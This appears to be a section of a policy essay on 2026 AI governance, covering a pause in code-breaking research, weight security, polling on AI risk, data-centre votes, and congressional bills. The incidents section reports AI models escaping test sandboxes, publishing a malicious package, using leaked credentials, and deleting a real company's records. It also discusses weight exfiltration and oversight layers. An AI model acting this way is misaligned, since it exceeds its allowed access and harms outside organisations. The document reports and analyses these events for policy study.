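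### The pause in code-breaking research

The most drastic government response so far concerned encryption, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

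The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked the companies to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. In a Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two unnamed people said all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to "post-quantum" encryption, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist future quantum computers. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By 5 December officials and companies were trying to calm people down, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe in *The world is not ending*.

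That day Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would add safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They also promised to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

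The statement did not mention a pause and even endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Sam Altman was more accommodating the next day, when he said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

According to the Reuters story, the NSA is considering going further by requiring security clearances for sensitive work in this field and a first look at any important discovery. Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually failed.

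If the unnamed sources are right, a government secretly asked private companies to stop legal research, and they stopped within months, without a new law or treaty. That would be the closest thing to an extraordinary measure in the AI record. Amodei has called pausing AI development infeasible, but his company apparently halted one part of it for more than a month.

But the NSA was protecting the nation, and it feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. An agency that breaks codes also has an obvious interest in being the first to see new ways to break them. A Chinese official could reasonably see the pause as an attempt to reserve a weapon for the United States.

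### Stepping stone or substitute

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national measures can be a "stepping stone" to macrosecuritization. A government can set its own agencies to work more easily than it can start a multilateral negotiation, and it can seek help later with whatever it cannot solve alone. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States gave up its programme for its own reasons before it signed the 1972 convention.

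The precedent is only partly convincing. Britain had proposed the treaty a year before Richard Nixon's decision, so his decision helped along an existing proposal. Nixon also gave up weapons that his commanders hardly wanted, whereas American officials want the best AI.

The opposite hypothesis is that warnings about bioweapons and cyberattacks crowd out the extinction warning. Governments have limited money and few experts, and they can satisfy voters by showing that they have dealt with terrorists and hackers. The narrower warnings also suggest that AI is dangerous only in the wrong hands. People who accept this will want to keep powerful AI away from enemies while their own side builds more of it, so the rivalry that Sears blamed remains.

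Khlaaf and Myers West argue that security language could also weaken civilian safety standards. Military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, so if armed forces accept unreliable AI in the name of national security, hospitals and power companies may eventually accept it too.

The British institute is the best evidence for the stepping-stone hypothesis, because officials used a security mandate to pay for research on controlling AI. Scott Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China also depended on the American government having methods to exchange. The American institute's narrower mandate fits the crowding-out hypothesis better. But American politicians had shown little interest in limiting AI development before the mandate changed, so the warnings about narrower threats may not have displaced anything. Both governments have become better at testing AI, but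 neither has used that ability to slow its own country's development of more powerful models.

### Protecting model weights from theft

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that if the American government makes AI companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal.

Some of the same precautions would help against an AI system that tried to escape. Imagine that a model's weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection that carries a gigabit a second, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing data to a megabit a second, copying them would take

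8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days, which gives guards much longer to notice. The limit works equally well whether the thief is a spy or the model itself. It is easiest to impose on models that only the company's staff use, since a public service has to send answers to millions of customers.

Better security can slow development as well. It was one reason for the training delay that Anthropic announced in November.

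But secure weights also make a lead more valuable, because they stop a rival from stealing what the leading country has built. In Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's illustrative payoff table, where racing alone is worth 2, a country needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too. If good security raised that payoff to, say, 6, the required confidence would rise to 1 / (11 − 6), or 20%.

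Security therefore makes theft and escape less likely while giving governments a somewhat stronger reason to race. Which effect is larger depends on how a government uses its protected lead. It could take more time over safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes, or decide that it can now safely spend more on winning.

### Which measures would also help against loss of control

The measures that governments and companies have taken differ greatly in how much they would do about AI that acts against human intentions.

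| Measure | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Some, because the software checks the order itself, whoever placed it |
| Verification of DNA customers | Little, if an AI system deceives or pays a legitimate customer |
| Software repairs under Project Glasswing | Some, because an escaped system would find fewer ways into other computers |
| Limits on who may use a model | Very little while the company's own staff go on using it |
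| Pause in code-breaking research | Little, because models' general mathematical ability keeps improving |
| Move to post-quantum encryption | Some, for the same reason as software repairs |
| Tests by the British and American institutes | Potentially large, if they test for loss of control and somebody acts on the results |

The most useful measures in the table protect a target against any attacker. Measures that check people's identity or intentions help only when a person is behind the attack. Security clearances, for example, would control which researchers work on codes, but would not stop a model from finding a weakness while working on something else.

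Even the useful protections mostly limit the damage a system could do after escaping control. None of them makes a system more likely to do what people intend, or stops a company from training one it cannot control. They might contain a system not much more capable than today's, but a superintelligent one would probably find a means of attack that nobody had guarded against.

The NSA may already have a stronger tool. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". A government that can block a model's release could do so on the grounds that people might lose control of the model, though this would not cover models that a company uses only internally. Outsiders do not know what standards the officials apply.

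The secrecy also limits what the review could lead to. Nixon publicly announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, so other governments knew this when they negotiated the treaty. China cannot know which American models the NSA has held back, so it has no reason to hold back its own in return.

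## Whether the public is a strong enough audience

Most Americans say AI worries them, but other problems come first when they vote. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A month later, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

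Sears treated the governments of the great powers as the audience that decides, so ordinary people matter in his theory only if they can influence those governments. Whether they can depends partly on salience, or how high an issue ranks among their concerns. A senator can usually ignore something that most voters mildly dislike, but not what they care about most.

Governments banned germ weapons even though the public paid little attention to the issue, but hardly anyone with influence wanted to keep them. The AI industry, by contrast, is rich and has a great deal to lose, and when voters aren't paying attention, legislators hear mostly from lobbyists.

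### How the form of a question changes the answer

According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of Americans polled by Ipsos in early 2026 agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Gallup asks an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). AI appears in Gallup's results only if people think of it themselves and put it ahead of every other problem.

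The Ipsos statement brings up AI for respondents, and they can agree with it without ranking AI against their other worries. Gallup makes people choose, and they tend to choose whatever is already on their minds. The same person can truthfully say that AI makes them nervous and then name inflation as the main problem. In the Ipsos poll, 63% also expected to use AI tools more in future.

Gallup's question may also understate concern about AI. If people fear that AI will take their jobs, or blame data centres for their electricity bills, Gallup may count their answers under unemployment or the cost of living.

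### What Americans want done

Poll results on AI policy depend heavily on what choices people get. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about an immediate pause. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between careful and fast development. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a poll that offered a choice between strict and minimal regulation. CBS News (2026) asked whether people trusted the government to act. The table also includes a YouGov poll for Yahoo News, reported in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

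| Poll of Americans | Date and sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025, adults | Should advanced AI development pause until it is safe? | Just under two-thirds in favor |
| Fox News | December 2025, registered voters | Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% speed |
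| CBS News | May 2026, 2,064 adults | Will the federal government ensure the proper use of AI? | 67% probably or certainly not |
| Rutgers | August 2026, adults | Strict regulation, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down? | 86% yes |
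| Quinnipiac University | September 2026, adults | What should AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

Almost two-thirds of respondents supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. About a year later, after much worse news, only 30% chose the option to stop in Quinnipiac's. The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an answer. Many people who support a pause when it is the only proposal apparently prefer something milder.

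Most Americans therefore accept that AI might threaten humanity, but fewer than a third choose the extraordinary measure when offered an alternative. Independent safety standards, which nearly everyone supports, are ordinary regulation. Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. The majority's concern is closer to the officials' view of the danger than to the extinction warning.

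### Whether September 2026 raised salience

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and Evan Hubinger's public agreement with him, got wide coverage. If warnings by insiders make extinction risk more salient to the public, polls from that autumn should show it.

The September poll in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series began a week before the resignation, so it is a poor measure of the warnings' effect. AI was not among the three issues that Saad found leading voters' priorities in late October. The warnings had therefore not made AI a top issue by then, though it could have become more important to voters.

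General attitudes to AI hardly changed. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% said so in September, after the warnings.

Fear of extinction may have grown, but the evidence is poor. In mid-September The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, compared with the 53% who had called that outcome likely in October 2025. People can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely, so the two figures can't show a rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives a better comparison. Between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives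 barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Much of the rise among liberals could have happened before September.

Fear of losing work has also grown. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. People may find it easier to stay worried about their own job than about human extinction.

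### The same gap over nuclear war

In the 1980s, Americans told pollsters that nuclear war frightened them, but few named it as the country's most important problem. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986), in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*, concluded that the fear was real, but that people ranked their present troubles higher because they saw nuclear war as distant and thought they could do nothing about it.

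Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed other surveys and found much the same. Most people expected a nuclear war to be utterly destructive, but seldom worried about it and did little to prevent it. The minority who campaigned were more likely to believe they could make a difference.

Vivid warnings did not necessarily help. In late 1983, scientists publicised the idea of nuclear winter and a huge American audience watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In a master's thesis on the two campaigns, Powell finds that the public considered nuclear war no more imminent afterwards. The autumn of 2026 may prove similar, since general attitudes to AI hardly moved, but it is too early to rule out a delayed effect.

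AI differs from nuclear war in two ways that might matter. Some of the people building AI expect a catastrophe within ten years, so the danger may not seem distant for much longer. Citizens may also be able to vote against the data centers that would house superintelligence, even if they can do nothing else about it.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local data centre measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won all but one.

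Over half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while five others banned all data centres. The biggest AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts, so either kind of ban keeps them out.

The voters' reasons had little to do with extinction. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. Other residents objected to noise and water demand.

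These 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, because people put such measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong. But national polls are consistent with the results. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Opposition came from most Republicans as well as from Democrats.

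Data centres are probably more salient to the public than extinction, which fits what Schuman and Fiske found about nuclear war. The harm from data centres is near, and a local vote can stop it.

### Whether anger about bills could carry a wider demand

A campaign against data centres could slow AI even if its members had never heard of superintelligence, because companies need these buildings to train more powerful models. Opponents are also already organised. The Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups with more than 525,000 members.

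Some politicians have already connected the two causes. Abdul El-Sayed, who narrowly won Michigan's Democratic Senate nomination in August, said that officials "cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails". Senator Ed Markey said after the election that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats swept Texas*).

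Companies can satisfy most of the voters' complaints without making AI any safer. They can pay for their own power stations, cool their chips with less water and build where few people live. If a town bans a data centre, the company may just build it in the next county or in another country.

The 1963 test ban is a discouraging precedent. Many Americans joined the campaign against nuclear tests because radioactive fallout was getting into their children's milk. The campaign achieved something valuable, since the treaty stopped tests in the atmosphere. But the superpowers moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Once the treaty had dealt with the immediate harm from fallout, the campaign lost most of its supporters. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* traces how public activism against nuclear weapons then faded until 1980.

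If most opponents of a data centre drop their objections when a company offers to cover all its costs, that will suggest the movement is about bills and water. If many still demand federal safety rules, as El-Sayed did, the wider cause will have gained supporters it could not have recruited by warning of extinction.

### How opinion reaches Washington

American voters can influence AI policy through Congress, which can pass AI laws, and through local governments, which decide where companies may build. Neither route leads directly to an agreement with China, because the president conducts negotiations and a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

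Members of Congress also have to notice that voters care. In April 2026 Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation. That judgment was soon outdated. By August, candidates in both parties were increasingly running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

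The industry has responded with its own political efforts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026) reported in June that AI companies were putting tens of millions of dollars into campaigns. Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026) describes how opposition to data centers led President Donald Trump to defend the industry.

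The partisan gap in YouGov's figures is a problem for people who want the extinction warning to reach this president. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, but they are now 17 points less worried. A Republican president can ignore, at little political risk, a fear found mainly among people who would never vote for him. American opinion on climate change has divided in a similar way since the 1990s, and climate laws have been hard to pass and easy to undo. Data centres don't divide the parties nearly as much, which is another reason campaigners might prefer to talk about them.

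Voters seem less attached to the race with China than their leaders are. In the Fox News poll, only about a fifth preferred speed, even when the question gave staying ahead of China as the reason. The result probably overstates their caution, since few people would say they were against being careful. Logan (2025) gives another reason not to rely on such answers, arguing in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that the public and national security elites differ over nuclear weapons partly because the public pays little attention to the subject and knows little about it. Opinions of this kind can change quickly once a president argues for the other side.

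The 1982 referendums on a nuclear freeze are the one close precedent for using ballots to influence arms policy. Voters in almost every state that held one supported a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year, but Ronald Reagan continued his military build-up. He later negotiated real cuts with Mikhail Gorbachev, and historians still disagree about how much credit the freeze movement deserves. Those voters had at least asked for arms control, which almost nobody did in the votes on data centres.

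### Opinion in China and Europe

Chinese citizens seem much less worried about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a technology their government promotes.

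Europeans are closer to Americans. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. None of these surveys measured salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. Gallup did when it asked people in 107 countries an open question about their country's most important problem. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each country between March and October 2025 (Axios, *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's*, 2026). The main answers were the economy, work, governance and safety (Gallup, *The World’s Most Important Problem*, 2026).

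China's leaders face no competitive elections, and Chinese towns can't hold binding votes on data centres. But the government watches public opinion closely, partly because it fears unrest. In 2007 thousands of people marched through Xiamen against a planned chemical plant, and officials moved the plant to a neighbouring city. After protests in November 2022 the government abandoned most of its Covid controls within weeks, although the controls were already failing.

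In both cases people were angry about something that affected their own lives, and in Xiamen the authorities only moved the danger elsewhere. A forecast about superintelligence is much less likely to lead to protests, and anyone who tried to organise a national campaign around it would take a serious personal risk. The more promising route to China's leaders is probably through scientists they already trust, such as Andrew Yao.

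Public pressure therefore falls mainly on one side of the rivalry. If American voters forced their companies to slow down, the Chinese government could gain ground without giving anything up. NATO governments had a similar worry in the early 1980s, when large peace movements pressed them to reject new missiles and the Soviet government allowed no independent peace movement. But a president who had to slow AI down at home would also have a strong reason to seek a matching limit from China quickly, while the United States still had something to offer in return.

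## Whether incidents and rapid progress have changed what governments do

Voters have put little pressure on the US government over the risk of extinction from AI, but events may have more influence. In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during tests, and new models kept improving quickly. Such incidents and rapid progress might persuade governments to accept limits on AI, although argument failed to persuade them to accept limits on nuclear weapons.

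The 1946 Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control failed even though the whole world knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. But the bomb had worked as intended, which gave other governments a reason to want one, whereas in the AI incidents, systems did harm that their developers had not intended.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox (a closed environment for tests) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed.

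There were similar reports about other developers' models. In August, Meta said that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, which it blamed on a testing company's misconfiguration (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, also during tests.

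Anthropic has published the fullest account. All four of its incidents happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a site for sharing Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

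At first Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning called the internet a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were partly at fault. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original test and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the network was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

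A misconfigured connection also can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, where its internet access was intentional.

The incidents show that developers cannot yet reliably make their models behave as intended. They are weaker evidence for scenarios in which AI takes over. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents comes closer to what Amodei and others fear.

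#### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest halts to training came from a company, OpenAI, which announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that under new rules, staff who receive an alert about a model have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the run immediately.

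OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited internet access. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is frightened enough, even in a race. But the pauses were short, OpenAI chose when to end them, and its competitors did not have to pause.

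### The White House Accord

The American government's main response came on 29 September, when President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
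2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duty and gives no one the power to halt anything. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), which describes it as self-regulation presented as Washington's answer to the safety failures. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres that day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

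On 3 December the companies agreed to a deadline of 31 December for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and publishing a plan for technical controls. They agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract.

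### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The least prescriptive bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report serious incidents, but would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing voluntary review, whose details are not public.

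The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, is the strongest proposal. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

| Response | Voluntary or binding | Could the government order a halt? | Does it name a threat to humanity? |
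|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No | No. It lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack other systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if passed, but without federal safety standards | Yes, by blocking a dangerous model | Not in the July definition of catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Binding if passed | Yes, by refusing approval | Schiff has described an "existential threat to humankind" in arguing for regulation |
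| SAFE AI Act | Binding if passed | Yes, through emergency orders | Not in its sponsors' announcement, which names public safety, infrastructure and national security |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below extinction, but none of the break-ins is known to have done harm on that scale.

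Testing and licensing are ordinary regulation. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of progress would come closer to an extraordinary measure than anything in the other two bills. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expected that such close control of AI models would probably require securitization first, but the bill's sponsors are trying to win that control with arguments about public safety instead. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further and ban superintelligence, but senators said in mid-September that his proposal was not moving, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

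None of the three bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will have more power in the next Congress, but Trump could veto a bill, and he says AI companies should police themselves. The bills would also limit American companies without matching limits on Chinese ones.

### Did the incidents cause the response?

The order of events is consistent with the incidents having prompted governments to act, but people inside the companies also issued warnings in the same months.

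| Date in 2026 | Incident or warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face | |
| 23 July | | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents | |
| Early August | Meta and Britain's institute disclose one each | |
| 18 August | | OpenAI announces its first pause |
| 8–12 September | Jacob Coxon resigns; Anthropic discloses a fourth incident; Amodei calls for slower progress | |
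| 20 September | A research model's internet access alarms OpenAI | OpenAI pauses its most capable models |
| 29 September | | White House Accord |
| 19 November | | Outline of the SAFE AI Act |
| 3 December | | MONITOR Act; deadlines under the accord |

Some of the response began before the first disclosure. In June a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois, the White House issued an order on AI security, and Trahan and a Republican colleague published a draft federal law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The printed text of the FRONTIER Act is timestamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, so its drafters must have written most of it before they heard about Hugging Face.

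Members of Congress were also using the language of extinction before the incidents, so the incidents cannot explain why they first did so. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised by Congress.wiki, would have had officials study whether AI could pose "existential threats to humanity" and propose options that included nationalising its development.

The incidents seem to explain some of the urgency. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and one of them, Ted Lieu, cited the hack as a reason, according to a report from his office. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "hack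 other companies' systems". The accord's clause against unintended hacking also closely matches what had just gone wrong.

The effects of the incidents are harder to separate from those of the warnings. Jacobs's co-sponsor Don Beyer gave both as reasons to act, as did a coalition of campaign groups in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Limits on the pace of progress entered a major bill only after employees and Amodei had publicly asked for them. There are too few events to support even a best guess, but much of the urgency may have come from the incidents and part of the remedy from the warnings.

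Rivalry with China remained part of the argument. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, treats the incidents as signs of worse to come and mentions the threat to humankind, but also writes that America cannot "cede ground to China". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

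#### Europe's delay

The European Union, by contrast, has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

Europe's delay of some AI rules is evidence against the idea that governments everywhere are tightening their rules, but it is weak evidence of how Europe reacted to the incidents. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly to make compliance easier for businesses. The postponed duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while separate rules apply to the most powerful general-purpose models.

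### How speed cuts both ways

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many AI tests into one index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about four months.

AI is also doing more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Progress is clearly fast, but the companies differ on how much AI is speeding it up.

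Rapid progress could help the warnings succeed. In Rendall's account, a technology becomes locked in once people have had time to build their businesses and armed forces around it. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence, so a government that stopped its development now would mostly take away expected profits.

But those expectations are already worth a great deal, and interests can evidently form before the technology arrives. Basu reports that Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In June the company had asked Congress for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). In October a draft bill it had circulated among lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker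 than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

Speed also leaves less time to make rules. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year, they would improve by

14 × 1.5 = 21 points

in that time, about four times the jump that set November's record. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but officials would have to use them without most of the tests and standards that the bill is meant to provide.

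AI development can outpace negotiations between countries, too. Anthropic released a stronger model before the United States and China had publicly explained how their incident channel would work. Rapid progress also makes evidence go out of date, so a company can answer a report about one model by pointing out that its successor behaves better, as Anthropic's newer models did in the simulated exercise.

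### Whether small accidents make people careless

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that their effect on policy depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for new measures after earthquakes, while hurricanes had few such advocates.

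The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 shows how a focusing event can lead to legislation. Congress had argued about oil spill laws for well over a decade, and within seventeen months of the spill it passed a law that, among other things, required new tankers to have double hulls. On that timescale, it is too early to say that the AI incidents have failed to produce a law. Action on AI also has plenty of organised advocates. The signatories of the September letter included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media as well as groups that exist to warn about AI.

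Anyone can see an oil spill, but people often learn about an AI incident only if the company looks for it and publishes what it finds. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident. A duty to report incidents, which the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts both include, may therefore matter more for AI than for oil tankers.

Small accidents can also reassure people. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. When luck alone had prevented a failure, they judged the manager much as they would after an ordinary success. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that describing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened made people more careful, while describing it as a disaster they had avoided made them less careful.

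Anthropic's two accounts could prompt these different reactions. A reader of the July version could conclude that someone had left a connection open and the company had fixed it. The September version reports that one model stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real, but carried on in most re-runs from the same transcript. Anthropic concluded that the good result might have been luck.

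Lawmakers have shown little sign so far of getting used to the danger, since the bills grew stronger between July and December. But five months is a short time, and each further break-in that does little damage may be less alarming than the last.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year, even though the accident caused no known deaths. The commission could do this because Congress had given it the power before the accident.

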